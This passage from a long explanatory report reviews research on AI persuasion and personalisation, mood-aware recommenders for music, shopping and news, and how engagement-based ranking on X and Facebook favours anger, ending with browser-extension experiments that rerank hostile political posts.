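The table does not show whether GPT-4 did better with the details than without them, which is the main question about personalisation. The paper originally reported that it did, by a statistically significant margin. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that result in *Author Correction* (2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected difference is +48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a P value of 0.07. They now say that this comparison cannot conclusively establish an advantage for personalisation.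 The details may well have helped, but GPT-4 may also have done well simply because it is good at debating.

The text of the debates doesn't settle the question either. GPT-4 wrote more analytically than people did, but on the features the researchers measured, its writing was very similar with and without the personal details.

### A much larger test

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants gave their opinion on a 100-point scale before and after talking with a model that was trying to change it. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The average difference in opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation was 9.4 percentage points.

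They tried three forms of personalisation:

- putting the person's starting opinion, and the reasons they gave for it, into the model's instructions
- training the model on earlier conversations together with the participants' opinions, reasons and nine facts such as age, gender and party
- using all of this information to train a second program, a reward model, which picked the most promising of several possible replies

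Personalisation helped only slightly. The pooled gain across all methods was 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than one point. Several other changes had far larger effects.

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, all methods together | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
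| Having a reward model pick each reply (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| Using a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

The models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Many of the claims were wrong, and instructing the models to use facts made this worse, lowering the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

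The more emotional approaches did worse than a bare instruction to be persuasive. These were deep canvassing, in which a persuader invites people to talk about their own experiences and feelings, and recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values. This is some evidence against the idea that a chatbot persuades best by working on people's feelings. But the arguments were about public policy, and a person choosing a face cream after a bad day may respond differently.

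### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Salvi and colleagues' headline increase of 81% and Hackenburg and colleagues' gain of less than half a point come from different comparisons. The 81% is for GPT-4 with personal details against a human without them, so it combines the effect of the details with the effect of replacing a person with a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models that had personal information with models that did not. The matching figure from Salvi and colleagues' debates is the corrected 48.7%, which is not statistically significant.

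That figure is still large but very uncertain, because only 150 people in the debates faced GPT-4 with personal details and 150 faced it without. Converted to odds using the 0.36-point estimate, Hackenburg and colleagues' 0.43 points would be a rise of about 3%. The interval in the debates runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, which includes both an effect that small and a doubling of the odds. The two results are compatible, and the larger study is much more precise, so a small effect is the better guess for now.

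Differences between the studies' designs might also have produced a real difference in results. People in the larger study said what they actually thought, over about seven turns, so even a model without a profile could learn a good deal about them. In the debates, participants argued for a side they had not chosen, so their words were a poor guide to their opinions. Personal details may help a model more when the conversation reveals less, but nobody has tested this explanation. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the small effect in the larger study, because its models received more information about each person than GPT-4 did in the debates.

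A company or campaign could therefore persuade people in conversation almost as well without personal data, as long as it had a well-trained model and people willing to talk to it. Between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. But Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people outside a paid survey would sit through a long political argument with a chatbot.

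### From fixed traits to passing moods

None of these experiments tested what the 2017 document described. The researchers gave the models facts that stay much the same from week to week, such as age, party or personality, and didn't measure how participants felt when they received the message. The small effect of personalisation in the largest study therefore doesn't show that timing a message to someone's mood would also have a small effect.

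The reward model comes closest to adapting to a person's mood. It scored at least 12 candidate replies in light of the conversation so far and picked the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. Conversations contain signs of irritation, boredom and doubt, so a model trained this way could also learn to adapt to mood without being explicitly trained to. For the open-source models, it added 2.32 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 points. That rate comes from comparing different instructions and may not apply exactly here, but most of the gain seems to have come from something else, which could be tone, timing or better arguments. For the leading commercial models, the reward model added only 0.63 points on average.

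Targeting people by mood could work better or worse than targeting them by traits. Wynn-Williams's claim that people buy more when they feel bad about themselves is plausible, and if it is true, an advertiser would gain by showing ads at those moments, even if everyone saw the same ad. But a system must first recognise those moments, and language models were only moderately good at naming the emotions that people attached to their own posts. A deleted selfie is also ambiguous, because the girl may have felt ugly or may have posted a better picture.

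An advertising platform could test whether an ad sells more when people see it just after deleting a selfie. It would wait until users deleted one, show half of them an ad immediately and the other half the same ad at a random time later that week, and compare sales. Suppose 1% of people buy after seeing the ad at a random time and 1.1% buy after seeing it immediately, a 10% rise in sales that would please most advertisers. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need about 320,000 people, split evenly between the two groups. That is more than four times as many as took part in all of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

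Facebook's document covered 1.9 million school pupils in two countries. Few universities could recruit so many people, and an ethics board would probably not let them test emotionally targeted advertising on insecure 14-year-olds. Facebook would also have sales data from many of its advertisers.

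## Recommenders that are told the user's mood: music, news and shopping

Outsiders cannot easily test whether advertisers profit from low moods, but several researchers have built recommenders that use a person's mood and compared them with ordinary ones. These studies cover music, shopping and news, and they are the most direct tests of explicit mood adaptation, though most are small.

### From a mood to a ranking

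A common design scores each song, article or picture for valence and arousal, and treats the user's mood as a point on the same two scales. According to *MeloTune* (2026), Spotify and Apple Music already give each track values for valence and "energy", which is roughly arousal, and mood-tagged playlists are routine.

Zeng's undergraduate thesis, *Enhancing Music Recommendation with User Mood Input* (2025), describes the calculation. Both scales run from 0 to 1, and the program measures the straight-line distance *D* between the user's point and each song's. It then picks songs at random, giving each a weight of exp(−*D*/*k*), because someone who is often in the same mood would keep hearing the same songs if it always played the nearest ones. The smaller *k* is, the more strongly the program favours songs near the user's point.

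Zeng places Linkin Park's "Numb" at valence 0.21 and energy 0.87, and Jason Mraz's "I'm Yours" at 0.71 and 0.44. Suppose *k* is 0.2 and an angry listener is at valence 0.2 and energy 0.9. "Numb" is 0.03 away and "I'm Yours" is 0.69 away, so the program is about 26 times as likely to pick "Numb". If the same listener wants to calm down, changing only the target, to valence 0.7 and energy 0.4, makes "I'm Yours" about 24 times as likely as "Numb". Whoever sets the target decides whether the program matches a mood or tries to change it, and a company could set it at whichever point keeps people listening longest.

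Trying to change a mood can have side effects. *Learned Parametric Emotion Editing* (2026) describes a filter that edits social media images to make them less arousing. In its user study, the edits had a small effect on how arousing people found the images (P = 0.042), but people rated every edited version as less pleasant than the original.

Strong emotions are a particular problem because programs have few examples to learn from. *Words to Waves* (2025), which describes another music recommender, examined EmoBank, a collection of texts that people scored for emotion from 1 to 5. Only six entries had a valence below 1.5 or above 4.5, and none had an arousal that extreme, so a program trained on this collection would have no examples of text scored as truly furious or panicked.

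### Music: a small test, two products and a patent

Zeng tested his program on people who logged in to Spotify and entered a mood. The program looked up songs similar to their favourites and showed them two unlabelled recommendations, one based on similarity alone and the other on both similarity and mood. Participants rated the mood-based songs 3.59 out of 5 on average and the others 2.67, with a P value of about 0.01.

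However, only six people took part, giving 27 ratings to each kind of recommendation. The statistical test treats all 54 ratings as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Ratings rose from 2.33 to 5.00 when people chose "relaxed" and didn't change for "distressed", but with so few ratings per mood, these differences could easily be due to chance. The thesis is also unclear about whether people entered the mood they were in or the mood they wanted. Nobody asked them how they felt after listening, so the study measured satisfaction with the songs, not their effect on mood.

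The French streaming service Deezer has offered something similar to the public since October 2021. Its Flow button plays an endless personal mix, and users had complained that it played songs at the wrong time, such as calming music during a Friday night party. They can now pick one of six moods: Chill, Focus, Melancholy, Motivation, Party, or You & Me. *Flow Moods* (Bontempelli, Chapus and colleagues, 2022) describes how Deezer's music experts labelled thousands of songs by hand and software learned from these to score millions more by their sound. Flow plays songs that suit the listener's taste and score above a threshold for the chosen mood. Deezer advertises Melancholy to people who want to "wallow in sorrow", so this option matches a bad mood instead of lifting it, which may be what the listener wants.

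In December 2025 Spotify began testing Prompted Playlist, a feature that lets paying subscribers in New Zealand describe the music they want in their own words. PPC Land's *spotify hands playlist control back to listeners with ai driven prompts* reports that they can specify a mood and that the software also draws on their entire listening history.

In both products the listener states the mood, but Spotify has also patented a way to infer it. The patent, *Identification of taste attributes from an audio signal* (Hulaud, 2021), describes software that analyses a person's voice and the background noise to work out what they might like to hear. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify’s latest invention monitors your speech, determines your emotional state*, the software could use intonation, stress and rhythm to classify a speaker as happy, angry, afraid, sad or neutral.

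The digital rights group Access Now asked Spotify to abandon the technology in April 2021, arguing that monitoring emotions would give the company dangerous power over users. Spotify (2021) replied that it had never used the technology in any product and had "no plans to do so". Access Now's *Dear Spotify* (2021) called for a public promise never to use, license or sell it. More than 180 musicians and human rights organisations backed that demand in May, and in November Access Now wrote to Spotify's biggest investors.

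The patent shows that Spotify was interested in the idea, but not that it built a product. The company's denial is narrow, because a streaming service doesn't need a microphone to guess moods. *Mapping Emotional Dynamics Through Music Consumption Patterns* proposes a research method for inferring how a user's emotions change over the day from listening history alone, but it isn't evidence that any service does this.

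### Stressed shoppers

The largest live test was on a French shopping website. Shi and Marini reported in *Can e-Commerce Recommender Systems be More Popular with Online Shoppers* (2016) that they used a program to infer stress from how people used the mouse and keyboard.

To build the program, they first gave shopping tasks to 100 of the site's customers. Half watched a relaxing video and then chose a camera for a friend, with no time limit. The other half watched a stressful video and then had 15 minutes to choose a photocopier for their organisation while a clock counted down. Using data from 53 customers, the program learned to tell the groups apart by their time on each page, clicks per minute, mouse movements and how long they held down each key. It then classified 87% of the other 47 correctly. But only the stressed group had a time limit, so the program may have learned to detect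 hurry instead of stress.

For two weeks, the site then randomly divided 52,896 shoppers into three equal groups and varied when it showed them recommendations.

| When the site showed recommendations | Shown | Clicked | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As normal | 88,215 | 1,411 (1.60%) | 2,602 (2.95%) |
| Only when the shopper seemed stressed | 24,271 | 199 (0.82%) | 796 (3.28%) |
| Only when the shopper seemed relaxed | 64,399 | 1,256 (1.95%) | 1,848 (2.87%) |

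Shi and Marini conclude that websites should wait until shoppers are relaxed. Waiting gave the best click rate but 11% fewer total clicks than showing recommendations as normal, because stressed shoppers do sometimes click. A company that only counts clicks would therefore keep interrupting them. But stressed shoppers closed four recommendations for every one they clicked, so a company that also cares about annoying its customers might stop. It would be better off stopping if each closed recommendation costs it more than a quarter of what a click earns.

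These results are some evidence against the idea that people in a bad mood are generally easier to sell to. Shoppers who seemed stressed clicked less than half as often as those who seemed relaxed. The experiment did not directly test Wynn-Williams's claim to senators that advertisers know people buy more when they feel bad about themselves, because stress is not the same as insecurity and the experiment did not measure purchases.

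### News rewritten in an emotional tone

A news site can use a language model to change an article's tone to suit a reader, instead of having to find an article that already fits. In *Hope, Fear, or Anger?* (2025), Eknes-Riple, Jeng and colleagues tested this on 150 Americans. They had GPT-4o write hopeful, fearful and angry versions of 150 *Washington Post* opinion articles on politics, immigration and climate.

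Participants said whether they currently felt hope, fear or anger, and named their most and least preferred topics. They then saw rewritten articles on those two topics. For some participants, chosen at random, the articles on the preferred topic matched their feeling in tone and those on the least preferred topic did not. For the rest, this was reversed. Everyone then picked a favourite article. The table shows the odds of an article being the favourite, relative to one on the least preferred topic in a tone that did not match.

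| | Tone did not match | Tone matched |
|---|---|---|
| Least preferred topic | 1 | 3.82 |
| Most preferred topic | 7.38 | 9.40 |

Matching the tone nearly quadrupled the odds for the least preferred topic, but the estimate is imprecise, since its P value of 0.015 implies a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 11. Eknes-Riple and colleagues suggest that matching the tone could draw people to news they usually avoid. Topic mattered more than tone. An article on the preferred topic in the wrong tone had about twice the odds of an article on the least preferred topic in the matching tone.

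They also measured how the three tones affected reading and clicking, regardless of how the reader felt. People spent about 12 seconds longer on angry articles than on hopeful ones (interval 0.5 to 24 seconds), but the difference between angry and fearful articles was not statistically significant. The odds of a click were 44% higher for fearful articles than for the others and 26% lower for hopeful ones, while an angry tone made no clear difference. Tone accounted for very little of the variation in clicks. The comparison had no neutral versions, so we cannot tell whether fear attracted readers or hope put them off.

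The same technique could therefore serve two different purposes. Suppose an angry reader usually avoids news about climate change. An editor who wants her to read more widely could offer her an angry article about it, and she might learn something she would otherwise have missed. A system designed only to increase clicks and reading time might instead give her fearful and angry versions of the politics stories she already likes, and do the same for readers who arrived feeling hopeful.

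Even the well-meaning editor might make her angrier. Eknes-Riple and colleagues asked about feelings only at the start, so they could not check this, but other experiments suggest that negative rewriting does affect readers:

- In 2024, Jeng, Kasangu and colleagues, in *Negativity Sells?*, showed 300 people news previews with positive or negative headlines written by GPT-4, some with images. Negative headlines and images made people feel worse, while positive ones had little effect. People who saw the negative ones were also more willing to pay for the news service.
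- *Emotional Reframing of Economic News using a Large Language Model* (2024) tested economic news on 200 people. As Eknes-Riple and colleagues summarise it, angry and fearful versions produced stronger negative emotions than a neutral version, and hopeful ones had little effect.
- Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, report that extreme emotional language increased negative feelings and reduced trust among about 180 Americans. Elsewhere, however, the paper calls the changes produced by emotional tone minimal.

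*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* analysed a much larger set of randomised headline tests, more than 150,000 on 398 news platforms, and found that negative language had no average effect on how many readers a headline attracted. The effect varied widely between platforms. In the paper's experiments, people looking for credible information suspected that negative headlines were meant to manipulate them, and engaged less. People reading for enjoyment sometimes found the same language more appealing.

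A system could exploit negativity even if its average effect on clicks were zero. If fearful headlines raise clicks on some sites and lower them on others, software that learns from each site's clicks could use them only where they raise clicks.

### Satisfaction, engagement or stability

When a recommender is told that a user is angry, its response depends on its goal. If it is designed for satisfaction, it offers whatever the user is likely to rate highly, which might well be angry music. If it is designed for engagement, it offers whatever will keep the user clicking or listening, even if they later regret the time. If it is designed for emotional stability, it tries to calm them. Stability is not always a good goal either, since a bereaved person has reason to be sad and a news feed designed to keep people calm might leave out news of a war.

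Jain and colleagues tried to combine engagement with stability on their simulated video platform. The program that takes over when a bad mood persists maximises this reward:

*R* = *R*<sub>eng</sub> + α*R*<sub>emo</sub> + β*R*<sub>cause</sub>

The first term, *R*<sub>eng</sub>, rewards engagement. *R*<sub>emo</sub> adds a fixed bonus each time the user moves from a negative state to a neutral or positive one. *R*<sub>cause</sub> rewards improvements in behaviour that a statistical analysis linked to later mood. The weights α and β set how much the last two terms count.

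Over 30 simulated days, the average time in negative states fell from 5.22 days to 2.14, while engagement fell by only 2.25%. However, the simulation inferred emotions from engagement, so getting "stressed" users to scroll less and watch more could count as emotional recovery.

A further comparison suggests that the bonus for recovery did little. Without it, users had 15.45 negative days, compared with 14.98 with it, and they recovered slightly sooner, after 7.74 days instead of 7.82. (These totals are so far from 2.14 that the two comparisons must count negative days differently.)

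The bonus also creates a bad incentive because it rewards improvements in mood. Someone who repeatedly gets upset and recovers earns the program more bonuses than someone who is content all month, so a system that plans ahead could learn to let people become upset in order to cheer them up again. This doesn't seem to have happened in the simulation, where the share of users who swung repeatedly between intense good and bad moods fell from 57.5% to 0.4%. Subtracting the same bonus whenever a user relapsed would remove most of the incentive.

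No commercial service is known to use such a reward. Deezer asks listeners for their moods, but Bontempelli and colleagues give the percentage of users who listen through Flow as their measure of success. They withhold the figures and do not report whether anyone felt better.

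## Whether ranking by engagement favours anger: X and Facebook

Deezer lets listeners choose a mood, but the main feeds on X and Facebook have no such option. Both rank posts mainly by engagement. Whether this favours anger depends on how much each kind of reaction counts and on what people do when a post makes them angry. X, called Twitter until July 2023, has published enough of its ranking formula for outsiders to examine the weights.

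### How a ranking score is built

On 31 March 2023 Twitter released much of the code behind its feed. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* that no major platform had published its engagement formula before. For every tweet a user might see, software trained on past behaviour predicts the chance that this user will like it, retweet it, reply to it and so on. It multiplies each chance *p* by a fixed weight *w* and adds up the results:

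score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> + …

Tweets with higher scores appear higher in the feed. Twitter revised the weights soon after the release. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, gives a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet, a figure that probably comes from the first version. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the revised weights for the first four actions in the table, and *Twitter thoughts for you* (2026) lists the other two.

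| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Click on the author's profile | 12 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 |
| Report the tweet | −369 |

The weights multiply the predicted chance of each action, so the table doesn't mean that Twitter valued one reply as much as 27 likes. Replies are much rarer than likes. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the code that X published in August 2026, points out that rare actions need larger weights to affect the score at all.

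An invented example shows how the formula can still favour a provocative tweet. It leaves out profile clicks and authors' responses.

| Tweet | Chance of a like | Chance of a retweet | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's good news | 10% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.087 |
| An insulting political claim | 2% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.285 |

The good news would draw more than twice as many reactions in total, but the insult would score over three times as high, almost entirely because of replies. The score, like any count of replies, doesn't reflect their tone.

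The chance that a user will report a tweet lowers its score. If the user had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting the insulting tweet, its score would fall by 0.369, to below zero. A chance of about 1 in 1,900 would be enough to rank it below the good news. The formula therefore favours tweets that make people angry enough to reply, as long as those people are very unlikely to report the tweets.

No one can work out from the weights how often real tweets fall into that range. As Narayanan explains, Twitter could not release the trained models or the data behind them without violating users' privacy, so outsiders could not run the system to see what it would recommend. They had to examine people's feeds instead.

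### Facebook's angry face

Facebook lets people respond to a post with a like or an emoji, such as an angry face. According to leaked internal documents, the company at one time gave emoji reactions, including anger, several times the weight of a like in its ranking. It later cut the weight of the anger reaction.

Weighting all emojis equally, but above likes, would have been enough to favour angry posts over mildly pleasant ones. Someone who approves of a holiday photo can just press "like", but someone outraged by a news story has to choose an emoji to show it, so the outrage adds more to the score.

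The Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions* reports that Facebook's own researchers found the algorithm was prioritising posts with emoji reactions, especially angry ones, and that these posts tended to keep users more engaged. The company's data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were "disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and fake news". That is a correlation, and readers use the angry reaction for different reasons. They may be angry at a post, or may share its author's anger about a real injustice, so reducing the weight given to angry reactions probably pushed down some accurate reporting too.

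This case falls between explicit and implicit mood adaptation. Users who clicked the angry face told Facebook how they felt much more clearly than typing speed or mouse movements could. But the formula counted the click as another sign of engagement, so a user's anger at a post became a reason to show it to more people.

An internal Facebook team had also warned in 2018 that the company's "algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021). The study itself found that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that this affected sharing much more than emotional language did.

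### An audit of two Twitter timelines

Figures on sharing like these cannot show what a ranking algorithm adds, because the feed might only be delivering angry posts from accounts that people chose to follow. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) addressed this problem by comparing two timelines for the same person at the same time.

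The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, a few weeks before the company published its code. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-based timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. A browser extension covered the page during collection so that participants would not see the tweets early. Participants then rated the author's emotions and their own for each tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also answered questions about the tweet's hostility to the other side and how it made them feel towards each side.

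The table shows how tweets from the engagement-based timeline differed from those in the chronological one, in SD.

| Emotion | Expressed by the author | Felt by the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | +0.47 | +0.27 |
| Anxiety | +0.23 | +0.12 |
| Sadness | +0.22 | +0.09 |
| Anger, political tweets only | +0.75 | +0.37 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement-based timeline would express more anger than a random one from the chronological timeline about 63% of the time, and would make the reader angrier about 58% of the time. Both differences are moderate, and many tweets in both timelines would have made nobody angry.

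Tweets in the engagement-based timeline were also more partisan and more hostile to the opposing party (both 0.24 SD). They made readers feel worse about the other side (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD).

The 0.27 SD rise in readers' anger is not comparable with the 0.02 SD changes in word counts in Facebook's 2012 experiment. Milli and colleagues asked people how each tweet made them feel just after they had read it, and that feeling may pass within a minute.

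Readers also felt happier with the engagement-based tweets, by 0.12 SD. The researchers had predicted this, but they had also predicted less anger, anxiety and sadness, and all three rose. They had reasoned that platforms test their algorithms for whether users come back, and assumed that pleasant feelings would bring people back. Sadness, the only low-energy emotion of the four, rose least, which fits the idea that ranking by engagement favours arousing material of any kind. But anger rose more than twice as much as happiness, so the algorithm did not favour pleasant and unpleasant excitement equally.

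Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the emotions of the tweets' authors, and its results broadly agreed with the readers'. But their sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and rating twenty tweets one by one is not much like scrolling. The audit also captured each feed at a single moment and did not measure participants' mood beforehand, so it can show that Twitter's selection was angrier on average, but not that Twitter gave angry people angrier tweets.

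The two timelines also differed in whose tweets they showed, not only in how they ranked them. The chronological timeline contained only tweets from accounts that the user followed. According to *Twitter thoughts for you*, Twitter said in 2023 that about half of the engagement-based feed came from such accounts. Tweets from accounts that the user doesn't follow may be angrier however a platform ranks them. To separate the two effects, an audit would need a third timeline that included randomly chosen tweets from those accounts.

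### Which accounts gained

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) used the same data to see which accounts became more visible in the engagement-based timeline. Accounts that posted more agitating content gained visibility, and so did accounts that Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, replied to or retweeted. Right-leaning accounts gained more than left-leaning ones, but this difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for posting style, Musk's attention and verification status.

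Musk's account gained the most. In a politically balanced subset of 376 participants, he appeared in the chronological timelines of 94 people and the engagement-based timelines of 179. Some of what the audit measured may therefore reflect one very prominent account during an unusual period for the company.

Efstratiou and colleagues say their work describes what users saw and does not test cause and effect. If the pattern is real, though, writers have a reason to be more agitating, because it helps them reach more people. Those who learn this will post angrier tweets, which will also appear in chronological timelines. An audit that compares the two timelines on one day would miss that part of the effect.

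### Posts that clash with people's values

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Participants completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from their "Following" feed and from "For You", the feed that X's algorithm ranks. The researchers then labelled the values each post expressed and compared them with the participant's own.

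Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with those values than posts that fitted them.

The study traces the mismatch to replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article, states more broadly that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. But Epstein told 404 Media, for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that the meaningful mismatch appears when people reply.

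Such a small share could still have had a large influence on the ranking. Suppose X was still using the 2023 weights, and 6.8 of every 100 interactions were replies and the rest were likes. The replies would contribute 6.8 × 13.5, or about 92 points, and the likes about 47, so replies would supply two-thirds of the total. If the rest were reposts instead of likes, replies would still supply about half.

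Epstein and colleagues propose that this creates a loop. A user replies to an infuriating post to object, the algorithm learns that this user replies to such posts, and it shows more of them. The study observed which posts X amplified, which ones people replied to, and how both related to their values. It did not observe whether the algorithm learns from a user's replies, because nobody changed those replies to see whether the feed changed. X might amplify the same posts because they draw many replies from everyone, in which case one user's silence would make little difference. A direct test would randomly assign some users to spend a few weeks not replying to posts they object to.

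A post can also clash with someone's values without making them angry. Someone who values humility might disapprove of a post boasting about a new car but only find it boring. "Ragebait", meaning material that provokes anger to get a reaction, is therefore an interpretation of the result, though a reasonable one for posts that people reply to in order to argue.

### Democrats and Republicans

The pattern appeared across the political spectrum but was stronger among Democrats. According to the paper, Democrats reply to the many posts that clash with their values, and the algorithm learns from those replies. Epstein told 404 Media that he did not want to speculate about the reason. X might carry more right-wing content, or Democrats might be more likely to answer posts they disagree with.

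Some evidence supports the first explanation. Efstratiou and colleagues found that right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the algorithmic feeds of Democrats, Republicans and independents. If that was still true in late 2024, Democrats would have seen more posts they objected to than Republicans did, even if both groups had the same habits. Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes a later experiment with nearly 5,000 users, in which turning on the "For You" feed may have moved opinions in a conservative direction. That would also fit a feed that leans right.

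That would not rule out a difference in habits. Researchers could test for one by comparing how often Democrats and Republicans reply when they see equally objectionable posts. Until someone does, the result is weak evidence that Democrats are easier to provoke.

### X changes its reply predictor

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study on 18 August 2026 in a post quoted by 404 Media. He wrote that the reply predictor had contributed most to people seeing ragebait, and that X knew angry replies led to more of it. He said the study's conclusion was "no longer true", because in July X had given the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post". He said this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

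His statement is stronger evidence for the loop than the study is, because X can test its own algorithm and outsiders can't. The statement is also unflattering to the company. But he gave no figures, did not explain how X measures ragebait, and had an interest in presenting the problem as solved.

When Bier announced what seems to be the same change in July, he described a different problem. 9to5Mac quotes him as saying that the algorithm lacked data on which users follow each other, so friends appeared less often in people's replies. He said this had made the reply section feel "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize".

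The published code suggests a smaller boost than he described. JOPR reports that a reply has a basic weight of 5, and that X adds 15 for original posts by mutual follows. The total of 20 is four times the usual weight, so "15x" may be a loose description of the added 15. The weight is still 5 for everyone else's posts, ten times the weight of a like.

The change can nevertheless alter what people see. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of replying to a friend's post and a 2% chance of replying to a stranger's provocation. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. Based on replies alone, the friend's post would have scored 0.05 before the boost and the stranger's 0.075. With the boost, the friend's post scores 0.20 and ranks above the stranger's, which still scores 0.075. A user with few mutual follows would see much less difference, and an angry reply to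 a stranger still counts in that stranger's favour.

There is little evidence from outside X. *Twitter thoughts for you* reports that accounts one heavy user followed supplied 27% of his feed in April 2026 and 37% after the July change, so the share from strangers fell from 73% to 63%. If most ragebait comes from strangers, a tenfold reduction in ragebait would also require the remaining strangers' posts to have become much milder. One person's feed cannot settle whether that happened, though he thought his had improved greatly. An Engadget writer thought the opposite about their own feed in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*.

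*Twitter thoughts for you* suggests a more direct remedy. X could have its language model, Grok, read each reply and judge whether the writer is glad the post exists. X could then penalise posts that draw unhappy replies, or at least reward them less. The system would then adapt to users' moods explicitly rather than implicitly, to reduce anger. It would also penalise posts that make people unhappy for good reasons, such as a report of a massacre.

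### Whether people want what they react to

A defender of these feeds could argue that people reply because they want to. Some users enjoy arguing with opponents and others see it as a duty, and someone who corrects false claims about vaccines may be acting on deeply held values. People may also present themselves in surveys as more high-minded than they are. In Twitter's internal tests, which Milli and colleagues cite, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based timeline than with the chronological one.

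The audit gives this view some support. Participants liked the engagement-based tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06 SD, and were a little happier reading them. A feed built only from what people say they want also has a drawback. When Milli and colleagues simulated one, it contained less anger but also fewer tweets from the other political side. Epstein has a similar worry about feeds that match users' values.

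For political tweets, however, participants wanted the algorithm's selections less than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.18 SD. The gap is small, but it is in the category where the algorithm raised anger most. That is hard to explain if angry reactions to tweets mean that people want more tweets like those.

People can also enjoy something without being glad of it afterwards. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose from the first kind and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. A company that counts clicks could therefore conclude that people like a feed that is slowly driving them away.

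X's managers boasted of a tenfold cut in ragebait. They would have had little reason to do so if they had believed that angry replies showed what users wanted, so the boast also counts against that defence.

Users have some control over what they see, because the 2023 formula gave a large negative weight to feedback such as "not interested in this tweet". Narayanan advised people to spend time teaching the algorithm what they don't want. But this helps only those who know how the formula works. Users who object to a post in the usual way, by replying, raise the predicted chance that they will reply to similar posts, which then rank higher in their feeds.

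## Reordering the feed to reduce anger: field experiments

X's claim that it cut ragebait tenfold is hard to check, because normally only the company can give different users different rankings. Some researchers have got round this limit by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that reorders the feed before it appears. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used such an extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign.

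### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the method in detail. The volunteers were Democrats and Republicans who used X, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds had to be about politics or social issues. Whenever they opened the "For You" feed, the extension sent the incoming posts, about 35 at a time, to the researchers' server. A program picked out the political posts, and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, checked these for eight attitudes that can harm democracy, such as dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

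The researchers ran two experiments at once, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts so far down that participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised the number seen by 23%. Each experiment ran for three days with unaltered feeds, then seven days with reordered ones. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

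A yellow box occasionally appeared among the posts with a question about how angry, sad, calm or excited participants felt, or how warmly they felt towards the other party. They answered on a slider from 0 to 100. The table shows the differences from the control groups.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |
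| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |

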